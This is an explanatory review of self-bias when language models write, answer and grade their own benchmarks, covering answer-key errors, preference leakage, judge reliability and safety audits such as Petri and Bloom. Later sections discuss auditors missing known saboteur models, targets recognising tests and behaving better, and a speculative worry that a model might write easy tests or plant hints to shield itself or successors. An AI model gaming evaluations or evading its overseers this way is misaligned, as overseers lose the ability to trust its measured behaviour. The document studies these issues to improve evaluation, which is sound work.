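A high score on a self-written test may only mean that the test is easy. In their work on Silencer, a method for building one benchmark with several generators, Yuan and colleagues therefore compare each model with a group of reference models that take the same test:

relative performance = the model's accuracy / the average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative performance on the model's own benchmark − relative performance on a human-annotated benchmark

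Suppose a model scores 66% on a mathematics test it wrote, and the reference models average 60% on the same test. Its relative performance is 66/60, or 1.10. On a human-annotated test, the model and the reference models both score 72%, so its relative performance is 1.00. Its self-bias is the difference, 0.10, even though it scored lower on its own test than on the human-annotated one.

The researchers had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each write one benchmark in mathematics and one in language understanding. All seven then took every benchmark, along with two established exams, MATH and MMLU-Pro. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. With a reference average of 60%, these would equal about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

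Some of the models had probably been trained on questions from the established exams. A statistical check for this flagged two of the seven models on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro. A model that has seen the questions does unusually well on the human-annotated test, which makes its self-bias look too small and the other models' self-bias look too large. The averages of 0.103 and 0.058 aren't affected, because the seven models were also the reference group, and their relative performances on any one test must average exactly 1. The average self-bias is therefore how far the models' relative performance on their own tests was above 1, on average.

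Differences in difficulty are harder to rule out, because dividing by the average removes only part of their effect. A strong model might score 90% on an easy test where the others average 80%, and 60% on a hard one where they average 40%. Its relative performance is about 1.13 on the easy test and 1.5 on the hard one. If strong models tend to write harder tests, they will seem to have an advantage on their own tests even when they have none. Von Arx's team used a regression on control models, which is less prone to this problem.

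### Mistakes in the answer key

To find out where the advantage comes from, Yuan's team started from the human-annotated benchmark and let the model supply one ingredient at a time:

| Source of self-bias | What the model supplies | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys | The answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Question domain | The questions, reworded and answered by another model | 0.025 | 0.008 |
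| Language style | The wording of the human questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Self-bias on a fully self-written benchmark | Everything | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The researchers identify three sources of self-bias and attribute 67% of their total in mathematics, and 80% in language understanding, to wrong answer keys. The total is larger than the self-bias on a fully self-written benchmark (0.137 compared with 0.103 in mathematics), presumably because the sources overlap.

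A model that writes the answer key can gain from its own mistakes. Suppose models P and Q each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 70, each is right alone on 10, and both are wrong on the last 10, where they give the same wrong answer 4 times. With a correct key, they tie at 80%. If P writes the key and then takes the test, giving the same answers again, it scores 100%. Q scores 74%, 26 points lower, because it matches P's key only on the 70 questions both got right and the 4 on which they made the same mistake.

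Real gaps are much smaller, since generators usually check their keys and don't always repeat an answer. Yuan and colleagues prove that there is still a gain on average. Take T models, and let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to a question. Models agree with their own keys more often than with keys from a randomly chosen model in the group, and the average difference is

(1 / 2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y [pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y)]²

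A sum of squares can't be negative, so the average gain is zero only if all the models answer alike. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so the gain depends only on how the models' answers differ from one another.

The result holds on average but not for every model. Suppose one model answers X 90% of the time and Y otherwise, while a second picks X or Y with equal probability. The first agrees with its own answer key 82% of the time and with the second model's key 50% of the time. The second agrees with either key 50% of the time, so it scores no higher against its own.

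The split between the three sources is only approximate. To measure the effect of question domain, the team used OpenAI's o3-mini to reword the generated questions and write new answers, because human annotation for every setting would have been impractical. If o3-mini makes some of the same mistakes as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are also OpenAI models, those mistakes would be marked correct and the domain effect for those two models would look too large.

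The estimate for wrong keys doesn't depend on o3-mini, but it may be too high because it comes from answer keys that the models wrote for questions written by humans. A generator that writes its own questions can avoid those it finds hard, and would then make fewer mistakes in the key. Even so, o3-mini judged only 87.7% of the keys in the generated mathematics benchmarks correct on average, ranging from 81.9% for Qwen-Plus to 92.7% for QwQ-32B.

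### Mixing several generators

Silencer addresses each of the three sources. To broaden the questions, each generator lists attributes that a question can vary in, such as its topic or the number of reasoning steps, then merges all the generators' lists into one that it works from. To make the writing style less distinctive, a randomly chosen generator rewords each finished question. To improve the answer key, all the generators answer each question, and the one that wrote it reads their answers and reasoning before giving a final answer.

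Silencer then combines the benchmarks, taking more questions from some generators than from others. Every benchmark starts with the same weight, and Silencer calculates each model's weighted average score across all of them. It then gives more weight to the benchmarks whose scores correlate better with those averages, and repeats the calculation until the weights settle. This procedure needs no human-annotated benchmark.

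These are the results for mathematics with BenchMaker, one of the two generation methods that Yuan and colleagues tried:

| Version | Self-bias | Correlation with the human-annotated benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| One generator, with all three remedies | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| Equal mix of several generators, with all three remedies | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| Weighted mix (Silencer) | 0.014 | 0.939 |

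(The first figure is higher than 0.103 because these experiments drew their reference models from a larger group of 16.)

Across three subjects and two generation methods, the average correlation with human-annotated benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833, and self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation is Pearson's, which compares the models' scores rather than their ranking. Some models had probably seen questions from the human-annotated benchmarks, so even a perfect generated benchmark might not correlate perfectly with them.

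Most of the reduction in self-bias came from mixing benchmarks written by different generators. A generator that wrote a seventh of the questions has an advantage on only a seventh of the test, and the other generators' questions may put it at a slight disadvantage. In a separate experiment with equal mixes, self-bias was 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven. A team could skip the full procedure, which uses about 30% more tokens, and still get much of the benefit by dividing the writing equally among several models.

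Mixing generators reduces how much the errors bias results towards any one model, but most of the errors remain. After the generators had compared answers, o3-mini judged 89.2% of the answer keys correct, up from 87.7%, so it still judged roughly one in nine wrong. Benchmarks also get more weight when they agree with the group, so if most of the generators share a misconception, a benchmark from one that doesn't may lose weight.

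### When the writer also grades

Many tasks, unlike mathematics questions, have no single correct answer and need a judge. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied self-bias in translation, where the effect of a model writing the test could be separated from the effect of it grading the answers. The study used three frontier models of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. In the main experiment, one model wrote 200 texts in a language such as Bemba, which is spoken in Zambia. All three models then translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote them graded the translations. The researchers chose languages with little training data because the three models translate major languages almost perfectly, so their scores would differ little.

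They converted the grades for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best, and averaged them. Their definition of self-bias compares ranks instead of accuracies:

self-bias = the model's average rank on its own benchmark − its average rank on the other models' benchmarks

Across four languages, Claude's translations had an average rank of 1.123 on Claude's benchmark, 1.564 on Gemini's and 1.782 on GPT-4.1's. Claude's self-bias is its rank on its own benchmark minus the mean of its ranks on the other two, 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2, or −0.550. A negative value means that a model ranks better on its own benchmark than on the others. Each of the three models came first on its own benchmark, so someone choosing between them would pick a different model with each benchmark.

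This definition compares a model's self-ranking with the rankings from other models, which are also biased, whereas Silencer's uses a human benchmark. Suppose three equally good models each rank themselves first, with no ties. Each should have an average rank of 2, but it ranks itself 1 and gets an average of 2.5 from the other two. The measured self-bias is therefore −1.5, although each model's self-ranking is only one place too high. The figures from Xu and colleagues therefore probably overstate the error in each model's self-ranking.

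The team also tested the roles separately. When a model only wrote the texts, the team graded the results with MetricX-QE, an independent translation metric. When a model only graded, the texts came from an existing human-written collection.

| Model | Writes only | Grades only | Writes and grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.124 | −0.302 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.239 | −0.443 | −0.294 |
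| Claude Opus 4 | −0.093 | −0.303 | −0.550 |

Xu's team conclude that the biases from writing and grading a test compound. All three models favoured themselves more when they both wrote and graded than when they only wrote, and the difference was largest for Claude. But for Gemini and GPT-4.1, the combined self-bias was smaller than the self-bias from grading alone, whereas compounding would make it larger. The comparison is loose, as the researchers point out, because the two tests used different texts. Grading still appears to matter more than writing, so a builder who can replace the model in only one role should probably replace the grader.

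### Repetitive texts

Writing the test can give a model an advantage even when its instructions are worded neutrally. In some runs the models wrote a text together with a reference translation, and in others they wrote only the text. Gemini's translations from Bemba were much better in the first case, with a MetricX-QE error score of 2.73 compared with 8.49 when it wrote only the text. It apparently kept to texts it could translate, much as Claude kept to tiny menus when it had to write contest inputs and answers together. But all three models also favoured themselves when they wrote only the text and graded the translations afterwards, with self-bias in Bemba between −0.253 and −0.763. Asking for the question and the answer separately is therefore not enough to remove self-bias.

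Xu and colleagues think the remaining advantage in writing comes from each model's habits. They compared every text with its five closest matches, using a measure of overlapping character sequences that runs from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1's Bemba texts averaged 37.8 against its own other texts and about 32 against those of the other two models. Gemini's and Claude's texts also matched their own model's texts more closely, but by a smaller margin. All three models showed this pattern even though the instructions had assigned varied topics, styles and lengths.

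About 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's were plainly broken, repeating a four-word sequence ten times or more. One Aymara text by Gemini begins with a sensible remark about mobile phones and then repeats a single word dozens of times. Gemini translated it into a fluent English sentence without the repetition. Gemini's translations of its own broken Bemba texts kept the repetition in 81% of cases, compared with 87% for GPT-4.1's and 95% for Claude's.

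This can't explain all of the self-bias. None of Claude's texts were broken in this way, but Claude had the largest self-bias of the three models when it both wrote and graded. Its self-bias from writing alone was the smallest, which fits the explanation.

To reduce self-bias, the team kept only the 50 texts out of 200 that were least like the model's other texts. With MetricX-QE as the grader, self-bias shrank for all three models compared with the 50 most similar texts: from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini, from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1, and from −0.205 to 0.045 for Claude. The improvement was smaller, between 0.04 and 0.10, compared with a random selection, which a builder would otherwise use. When the models also graded the translations, the filter hardly helped GPT-4.1 (−0.280 to −0.265). The filter also requires four times as many texts as the benchmark needs.

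Language made a larger difference. In a second task, the models wrote and graded open-ended chatbot prompts instead of translations. The self-bias of Gemini and Claude was close to zero in English (−0.018 and 0.005) but −0.385 and −0.180 in Bemba. GPT-4.1 had about the same self-bias in both languages (−0.205 and −0.218), but part of this may come from lenient grading. In English, it gave all three models better average ranks than the other graders did, probably because it awarded more ties. A model's writing habits are therefore probably a minor source of self-bias in English-language safety benchmarks but a greater concern in multilingual ones.

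Small or open-weight generators may have more trouble in low-resource languages. Xu's team first tried Gemma3-27B, Mistral-Large-2411 and Qwen3-32B, and report that all three failed to produce good test texts in those languages. They give no failure rates, and the result doesn't show how the models would do in English. When the three models were themselves evaluated in Bemba, Gemma came first, Mistral second and Qwen third, whichever frontier model wrote and graded the test. They differed enough in quality that the graders' biases mattered little.

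### Benchmarks with better-checked answers

If wrong answer keys cause most self-bias, removing the questions that have them should reduce it. For *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had eight models write computer-science questions and dropped those that automatic checks flagged as ambiguous or wrongly keyed. They then compared each model family's accuracy on its own questions with its accuracy on everyone else's. Six of the eight families did better on their own, but by 2.6 points at most. Qwen models did 3.1 points worse on their own questions, and Claude 9.1 points worse.

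Much of this is due to question difficulty rather than bias, as Zheng and colleagues warn. Qwen's questions were the hardest of the eight sets. Average accuracy on them was about 4 points lower than on the other sets, which is enough to account for Qwen's deficit. Accuracy on Claude's questions was about 3 points lower than on the others, which explains only a third of Claude's deficit. The remainder may partly be chance, because only one Claude model took the test, on 243 of its own questions.

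Two other papers also found no clear advantage for models on tests written by their own family. *DevBench* (2026), a coding benchmark, used three generators from different companies, each of which wrote 684 candidate problems. Models did not do significantly better on problems from their own family, and the three sets ranked models similarly (Spearman's rho of at least 0.91). *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), which asks models to find anomalies in text, reports an average family advantage of about zero for four generator families.

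These results support the explanation based on wrong keys, but they could also arise because these studies measure the advantage of the writer's whole family, while Silencer measures the advantage of only the model that wrote the test. If only the writer benefits, averaging it with its relatives hides most of the effect. *RankJudge*, in which only the writer benefited, fits this second explanation. Spearman's rho between its two versions was 0.917 with all the judges and 0.979 without the two generators. To tell the two explanations apart, a study would have to report the writer separately from its relatives, with both checked and unchecked keys.

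### Wrong keys in tests of power-seeking

Neither Silencer nor the translation study measured safety behaviour. Multiple-choice tests of traits such as power-seeking have answer keys, so the largest source of self-bias in Silencer could affect them, though it would work differently. Every target attempts to give the answer in the key on a mathematics test, but on a power-seeking test the target chooses an option describing what it would do, and the key only determines how that choice counts.

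In a hypothetical test item, an assistant with temporary administrator rights can (A) keep them until the project ends or (B) hand them back and ask for a broader permanent role. The generator marks B as the power-seeking answer, but careful reviewers would mark A. If the generator avoids answers it classifies as power-seeking when it takes its own test, it chooses A, which the key marks as safe. A target model that also avoids power-seeking answers, but classifies them as the reviewers do, chooses B, which the key marks as power-seeking.

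Suppose the generator misjudges which answer is safe on 5% of the items, and picks the answer it considers safe 90% of the time. It scores 90% safe with its own answer key, but would score 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 10%, or 86%, with a correct one, so its own key raises its score by 4 points. A model that picks the answer it considers safe only 20% of the time would score 20% with its own key and 23% with a correct one, so the mistakes in its key make it look slightly more power-seeking. Self-written keys therefore raise the scores of models that mostly try to give safe answers, as commercial chatbots usually do, and lower the scores of the rest.

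Builders can check whether a generator's answer key favors it by having people or unrelated models write a second key for the same questions. They can then rescore the answers they have already collected, without rerunning the targets. If the generator's lead over the other targets shrinks, its key was helping it. The check can't detect an advantage from the choice of topics or the wording of the questions, since those stay the same under both keys.

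### Harmful requests without a key

A request for a phishing email has no answer key, so a model tested on requests it wrote can't gain by repeating its own labelling mistakes. Much of the self-bias that Yuan and colleagues measured would therefore be absent, leaving the smaller effects of topic and style. In mathematics, these were 0.025 for topic and 0.021 for style, but nobody knows whether they would be similar for refusals.

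But the problem can return in the grading. If a model wrongly classes some advice as harmless, a marking scheme it writes may accept that advice, and the model then gets credit for giving it. A judge can also favour models from its own family. *CAREBench* (2026), which covers child safety, found that judges were a little less likely to call a reply unacceptable if it came from their own family, though this barely affected the comparison between models. Judges may also favour models trained on their output, a problem known as preference leakage. Given how much grading mattered in translation, a model that generates a safety benchmark and is also tested on it shouldn't be the judge.

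Direct tests of self-bias on safety behaviour are rare. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese benchmark of medical ethics, includes one. In the benchmark, a conversation leads up to an unethical request. Four models wrote the conversations, and two judges scored each reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). The models tested included some from the same families as three of the generators (Claude, Gemini and Qwen).

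For each of these families, the researchers sampled 300 questions from conversations that the family had written and 300 that others had written. They subtracted each target's average score, to allow for differences in how safe the models are, and each question's average score, to allow for differences in difficulty. What remains should show whether a family does unusually well or badly on its own conversations:

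| Family | Own conversations minus others' | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | −1.11 | below 0.001 |
| Gemini | −0.05 | 0.61 |
| Qwen | −0.09 | 0.20 |

No model family scored higher on conversations generated by its own family, and Liu and colleagues conclude that Claude models score lower on theirs. If so, the benchmark slightly understates how safe Claude models are.

The result for Claude could also come from the adjustment for difficulty. Subtracting the question's average only works if every model's score falls by about the same amount on harder questions. Claude models score close to the maximum, so their scores can't vary much. For example, suppose they score 9.5 on mild conversations, where the average target scores 8.5, and 9.0 on harsh ones, where the average is 6.5. They are then 1.0 point above average on the mild conversations and 2.5 above on the harsh ones. If a Claude model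 wrote the mild ones, the calculation gives 1.0 − 2.5 = −1.5, even though Claude models answered them more safely. A generator that had learned to avoid harmful writing might well produce milder conversations. Claude's unadjusted scores on the two sets would show which explanation is right.

The models that screened the questions could also have given their own model families an advantage. A question stayed in the benchmark only if at least two of five models had refused it, and the team later evaluated models from all five families. The researchers compared these families with three models from outside the process, which averaged 6.17. Claude and GPT models scored far higher (8.81 and 8.75), Qwen about the same (6.27), and Gemini and DeepSeek lower (5.66 and 5.62). The researchers argue that a general advantage would have raised all five families' scores. That is reasonable, but Claude and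 GPT models might be safer and also have benefited from the screening, and three outside models are too few to separate these two effects.

The results for Gemini and Qwen are more informative than the one for Claude, because both families score near the average, where the adjustment for difficulty should work better. The published test statistics imply 95% intervals of about −0.24 to 0.14 for Gemini and −0.23 to 0.05 for Qwen, so an advantage of more than about 0.15 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely for either family. The Qwen result is evidence only about related models, since an older reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote the conversations and Qwen3 models answered them. The Gemini result is closer to a test of self-bias, because a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the writers and Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the two Gemini targets.

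## Generators, judges and targets that are related

The Japanese study of medical ethics could look for favouritism within model families because developers say which family a model belongs to, but they rarely disclose whose output they trained it on. A small open-weight target may have learned to answer questions by imitating GPT-4o, and a benchmark builder who picks GPT-4o to write or grade the test would have no easy way to find out.

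### Three kinds of relatedness

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much judges favour models trained on the output of a model related to the judge. They count two models as related if they are the same model, if one inherits from the other (because a developer built it from the other's parameters or trained it on the other's output), or if they belong to the same family, such as GPT. Models in a family usually share a design and much of their training data.

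In the main experiment, three "teacher" models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same 30,000 prompts. For each teacher, the team trained one copy each of two smaller "student" models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on that teacher's answers. It used the base versions of the students because the instruction-trained versions might already have learned traits from another chatbot. The students then answered 1,305 open-ended questions, and the teachers judged which of two students had given the better answer.

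Neutral judges should agree on how often GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's. Let WR(i, j) be the share of comparisons that judge j awards to the student of teacher i, and let AVG(i, j) be the mean of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). The preference leakage score for two teachers is

½ × { [WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)] / AVG(i, j) + [WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)] / AVG(j, i) }

If the students are equally good and each judge gives its own student 62% of the wins, both fractions are (62 − 50)/50 and the score is 24%. Li's team found a score close to this, 23.6%, for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The score was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama, so the last two judges showed no sign of favouring their own students over each other's. The pattern was the same for the Qwen students.

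Both large scores involve Gemini. The formula measures disagreement between two judges but can't identify which one is biased. Gemini may be the only judge that favours its own student, or GPT-4o and Llama may prefer similar answers. Human ratings of the same answers would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The team then varied the link between the teacher and the judge, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

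| Link between judge and teacher | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had itself learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Teacher had itself learned from the judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

Inheritance mattered almost as much as identity, even though the judge's preferences had to pass through two rounds of training to reach the target. Belonging to the same model family mattered much less. A benchmark builder who avoids judges from the target's family could therefore still choose a judge that directly or indirectly supplied the target's training data.

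Much of the effect seems to come from style. Judges asked to recognise their own students' answers did little better than guessing, but a small classifier trained for the purpose named the right student 82.4% of the time. In a follow-up with a newer Gemini judge, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after another model rewrote the answers to remove their characteristic style. The training method also mattered, as the score was only 5.2% when the teacher merely chose the better of two existing answers for the student to learn from.

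Mathematical questions showed the least bias, and questions with several acceptable answers, such as writing tasks, showed more. Safety verdicts are probably closer to the open-ended questions, although neither benchmark tested safety.

### From training data to test items

In all these experiments, the teacher wrote the student's training data and the judge graded the student. Nobody varied who wrote the test questions, so it is only an inference that a student also does better on questions its teacher wrote.

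Part of the inference is well supported, because students do pick up their teachers' style, and models that write test items tend to write in a recognisable way. It is much less clear whether this helps the student on a safety test. Familiar phrasing might make a harmful request easier for the student to spot and refuse, but the student might also have learned to answer anything phrased that way. The little evidence from earlier experiments is mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less brittle on updates written by a related model, but the Japanese study found no family advantage.

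On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, the judge is related to some of the targets. GPT-4 Preview grades the answers, and the Vicuna models learned from the output of OpenAI's models. Li and colleagues found that the three Vicuna models ranked 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, on average, than on LMArena, where people vote for the better answer. GPT-4 Preview itself ranked one place higher. The shift is small and the comparison covers few models, so other differences between the leaderboards could easily be responsible.

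Suppose a teacher model also writes the test, and that it treats requests for dangerous drug doses as harmless when the user claims to be a nurse. Its student learns to comply with every such request, but answers 90% of other harmful requests safely. An unrelated model safely answers 90% of the nurse requests and 85% of the others.

An independent test might contain 20 nurse requests in every 100. A test written by the teacher, which classifies these requests as harmless, might contain only 5. If the teacher also grades the answers, it marks every reply to those 5 as safe, whichever model wrote it.

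| Who writes and grades | Student | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent writer and judge | 72.0% | 86.0% |
| Teacher writes, independent judge | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Teacher writes and grades | 90.5% | 85.8% |

A 14-point deficit becomes a tie and then a 5-point lead. Switching to an independent judge would only restore the tie, because the 15 missing requests would still be absent. To recover the deficit, the builder would also have to set the number of items per topic without using the teacher.

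Bias in a related judge is hard to correct. Li's team collected human-labelled comparisons in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, and measured how much more often the judge wrongly preferred that answer than wrongly rejected it. The difference was originally 17.8 points, and 18.3 with a prompt meant to reduce the bias. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate calibration set cut the difference to 7.3.

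### A judge checked on one model's answers

Builders usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a sample of answers. If the judge is wrong on 10% of the sample, they assume it will be wrong about as often on the next model's answers. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, worked out what such a sample can guarantee. (What they call the generator is the model whose answers the judge grades, in other words the target.)

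Their method takes an existing safety judge, adapts it to a set of labelled examples and produces a certificate, an upper limit on the judge's true error rate that holds with 95% confidence. PAC-Bayes theory allows them to use the same examples for the training and the certificate, provided that the adaptation is simple. Simplicity here means the number of bits needed to store the change to the judge. If r is the error rate on n examples, the certificate is the value of R above r that solves

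r ln(r/R) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − r)/(1 − R)] = { K + ln[(2 + √(2n))/0.05] } / n

where K is about 0.69 times the number of bits, plus a small overhead. One adaptation in the paper takes only 80 bits, which makes K about 63. With a measured error rate of 10%, the certificate would be about 27% for 792 examples, the size of the smallest dataset in the paper, and 10.7% for the 300,567 examples of the largest. The actual certificates for the most compact judges on that largest dataset were between 17% and 23%. The usual way of adapting a model stores so many more bits that its certificate was 100%, which guarantees nothing.

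Lamb and colleagues' guarantee applies to only one source of examples. They define the error rate over prompts from a fixed distribution and answers from a fixed target with fixed settings, and state that the guarantee does not cover a change to any of these. This makes it hard to apply to a benchmark, where a new generator changes the prompts and every new target changes the answers.

The certification sample can mix answers from several targets, but the certificate then limits only the average error across them. A judge that is wrong on 5% of the answers from each of nine targets and 55% of those from a tenth target has an average error of 10%.

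The judge may work just as well without the guarantee, but Lamb's team did not test this. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* cites an experiment in which small changes in writing style alone raised a judge's miss rate on harmful replies by up to 24 percentage points. Suppose two targets both give harmful replies 20% of the time, and the judge misses 5% of the first one's and 29% of the second one's. Their measured rates would be 19% and about 14%, and the second target would look safer only because of how it writes. So a builder should label a few answers from each target, not just from the one available when the judge was set up.

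### Judge effects and generator effects

The same study of judge configuration tested 12 wordings of the judging instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The ranking of the six targets stayed mostly the same across wordings, but their scores changed much more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's replies to 400 requests harmful with one wording, and 37.5% of the same replies harmful with another.

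The gap between the extremes of 12 wordings isn't comparable with the difference between two generators. Changing the wording given to the judge moved a target's score by about 5.5 points, averaged over all pairs of wordings and all six targets. Changing the generator moved scores by an average of 5.6 points in Choi and Kwon's brittleness test and 3.4 points in Fu's long-text test. The effects look similar in size, but the evidence for the effect of the judge's wording is much firmer because the judge graded the same replies under all 12 wordings. Each new generator wrote new items, and the samples were small enough that shifts of a few points could arise by chance.

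Most of the wording effect came from the 100 copyright requests, which had a swing of 39.6 points between wordings, compared with 4.3 for chemical and biological weapons and 3.5 for cybercrime. Weighted by the number of requests, copyright probably accounts for about four-fifths of the overall swing. It is hard to say whether a paraphrase of a song lyric is harmful, so small changes in the instructions change the judge's verdict. A generator that writes many requests of this kind therefore makes the benchmark more dependent on its judge, and the effects of the generator and the judge can't be fully separated.

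A supplementary experiment divided the 12 wordings among three judge models, and the average Kendall's tau between rankings fell from 0.89 to 0.74. GLM-5 looked like the strictest judge, with an average harmful rate of 14.2%, against 8.6% for MiniMax M2 and 7.9% for Sonnet. But GLM-5 had received the four wordings that made Sonnet strictest too. The published rates allow a fairer comparison:

| Judge | Average harmful rate | Sonnet's rate with the same wordings |
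|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 14.2% | 17.0% |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.6% | 11.6% |

With the wording held constant, Sonnet was the strictest of the three judges by about 3 points. Sonnet was also one of the six targets, and its harmful rate ranged from 4.8% to 21.9% depending on how the researcher worded its instructions. It is unclear whether Sonnet judged its own replies too leniently, because checking this would require other judges' verdicts on the same replies with the same wordings.

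### Developers that test their models with their own models

AI companies run many of the most important safety tests on the models they build, and they have good models of their own to write and grade those tests. Anthropic has published two of its tools, which differ in how much of the work they leave to a model.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) starts from short instructions. One describes a wealth-management firm whose AI adviser discovers that tomorrow's update will make it push high-risk investments on every client. An auditor model turns the instruction into a conversation with the target model, playing the user and inventing the files and tools. A judge model then scores the transcript for 36 qualities, such as deception. Anthropic has people supply the basic ideas because it finds current models poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch.

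For its first published results, Anthropic tested 14 models from several developers on 111 such instructions. It used all 25 auditor and judge combinations of five models: two of its own (Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4), two from OpenAI (GPT-5 and o4-mini) and one from Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro). It found slight evidence that some judges favour their own family. GPT-5 rated GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than the other judges did, but mostly agreed with them about other companies' models.

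Averaging over the judges reduces such a bias but doesn't remove it. If every judge scored related models 0.10 too low on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the average would be 0.04 too low for Claude and GPT models, 0.02 too low for Gemini models and correct for all other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 came out roughly level as the safest models. Anthropic singled out Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 for deceiving users, and of these only Gemini 2.5 Pro had a related judge. The difference may well be real, and recalculating each target's average without the models related to it would show how much of the difference remains. Anthropic already has the data to do this from its 25 combinations.

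*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that automates more of the work. The researcher supplies a definition of a behaviour and, optionally, a few examples. A model then invents the scenarios, plays them out and grades the results. Claude Opus 4.1 did all three steps for the published benchmarks, which cover 16 models from various developers.

The team gives a practical reason for that choice. It labelled 40 transcripts by hand, and of the judges it tried, Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human scores most closely, with a Spearman's rho of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Opus was also the best at bringing out hidden traits. In one test, the team secretly instructed a Claude model to become more and more cheerful. On a ten-point scale, Opus found a difference of about 6 points between this model and the normal one, while GPT-5 found a difference of about 1.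 Requiring an unrelated evaluator could therefore mean missing the behaviour.

Gupta and colleagues note that they refined the judging instructions by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which probably helped these two models win. Anthropic had likewise tuned Petri's judging instructions for Opus 4.1. A company that develops its tools with its own models will tend to find that those models work best in them.

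The rho of 0.86 also doesn't rule out favouritism. If Opus scored every Claude transcript one point too low, the order of the 40 transcripts would change only a little and rho would stay high. A better check would compare the gap between human and model scores for Claude targets with the gap for other targets, and would need many more than 40 transcripts spread over 12 behaviours.

Changing the model that writes the scenarios also changes the test. When Gupta's team had several models write politically sensitive questions from the same definition, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4's leaned towards the Democrats more than any other model's. The team didn't rerun the 16-model benchmarks with a second evaluator, so nobody knows how many places the targets would move in the rankings.

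A relationship between generator and target might also affect whether the target recognises that it is being tested. A target that does may behave better than usual, and text from a related model may be easier to recognise as artificial. Only four of the 16 targets repeatedly showed such awareness in the Bloom benchmarks: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4. The three Claude models are related to the model that generated the scenarios, but Grok is not, and newer models may simply be better at recognising tests. Running the same scenarios with GPT-5 or Gemini as the evaluator would show whether the Claude models then recognise the test less often.

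### What outsiders add

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on the company's methods, reports that the assessment runs 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, with separate models as investigator and judge. Based on this audit, Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date.

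A critic of the assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 objects that its evaluators came largely from the same model family as the target, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. This objection is stronger for comparisons with other companies' models than for comparisons between Claude models, because a judge that is equally lenient towards all Claude models still ranks them correctly. But judges may not be equally lenient towards all Claude models if they favour closely related models over distantly related ones, as they did in Li's experiments.

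Anthropic has taken some steps to address this. It gave Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as neutral. Meridian now maintains the code, but each user still chooses which models write and grade the tests. In 2025 Anthropic also ran its auditing agent on OpenAI's models as part of an exchange between the companies, and found concerning behaviour in simulated tests of models from both. This widened the range of targets, but testing for shared blind spots would require running another company's auditor and judge on Claude.

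Outside evaluators have also examined Claude models directly. The UK's AI Security Institute used an early version of Petri on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the tool has since become a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Agreement between the institute and Anthropic is weaker evidence if both used the same tool with the same judge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that tests by METR, an independent evaluator, were consistent with the company's own conclusions, but those tests covered the model's ability to speed up AI research, not its behaviour in the audit.

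In the most informative check, Anthropic ran its audit on three models known to be saboteurs to see whether it would catch them. The automated auditor exposed one on its own. A person found the other two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. The automated scores were therefore good enough for choosing which transcripts to read, but not for replacing the human reader. Repeating the experiment with auditors from different developers would show whether an auditor is more likely to miss a saboteur when the two models are related.

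### Could a generator weaken a test on purpose?

Some researchers worry that a future model might protect itself or its successors by writing easy tests, or by planting hints that other models can pick up. No published experiment appears to test this hypothesis directly.

The answer hints in the 2022 model-written questions are poor evidence of intent, because a much weaker model wrote them and was probably copying its training data. Easy tests aren't evidence of intent either, since a generator that must also supply the answers tends to keep to tasks it can do reliably.

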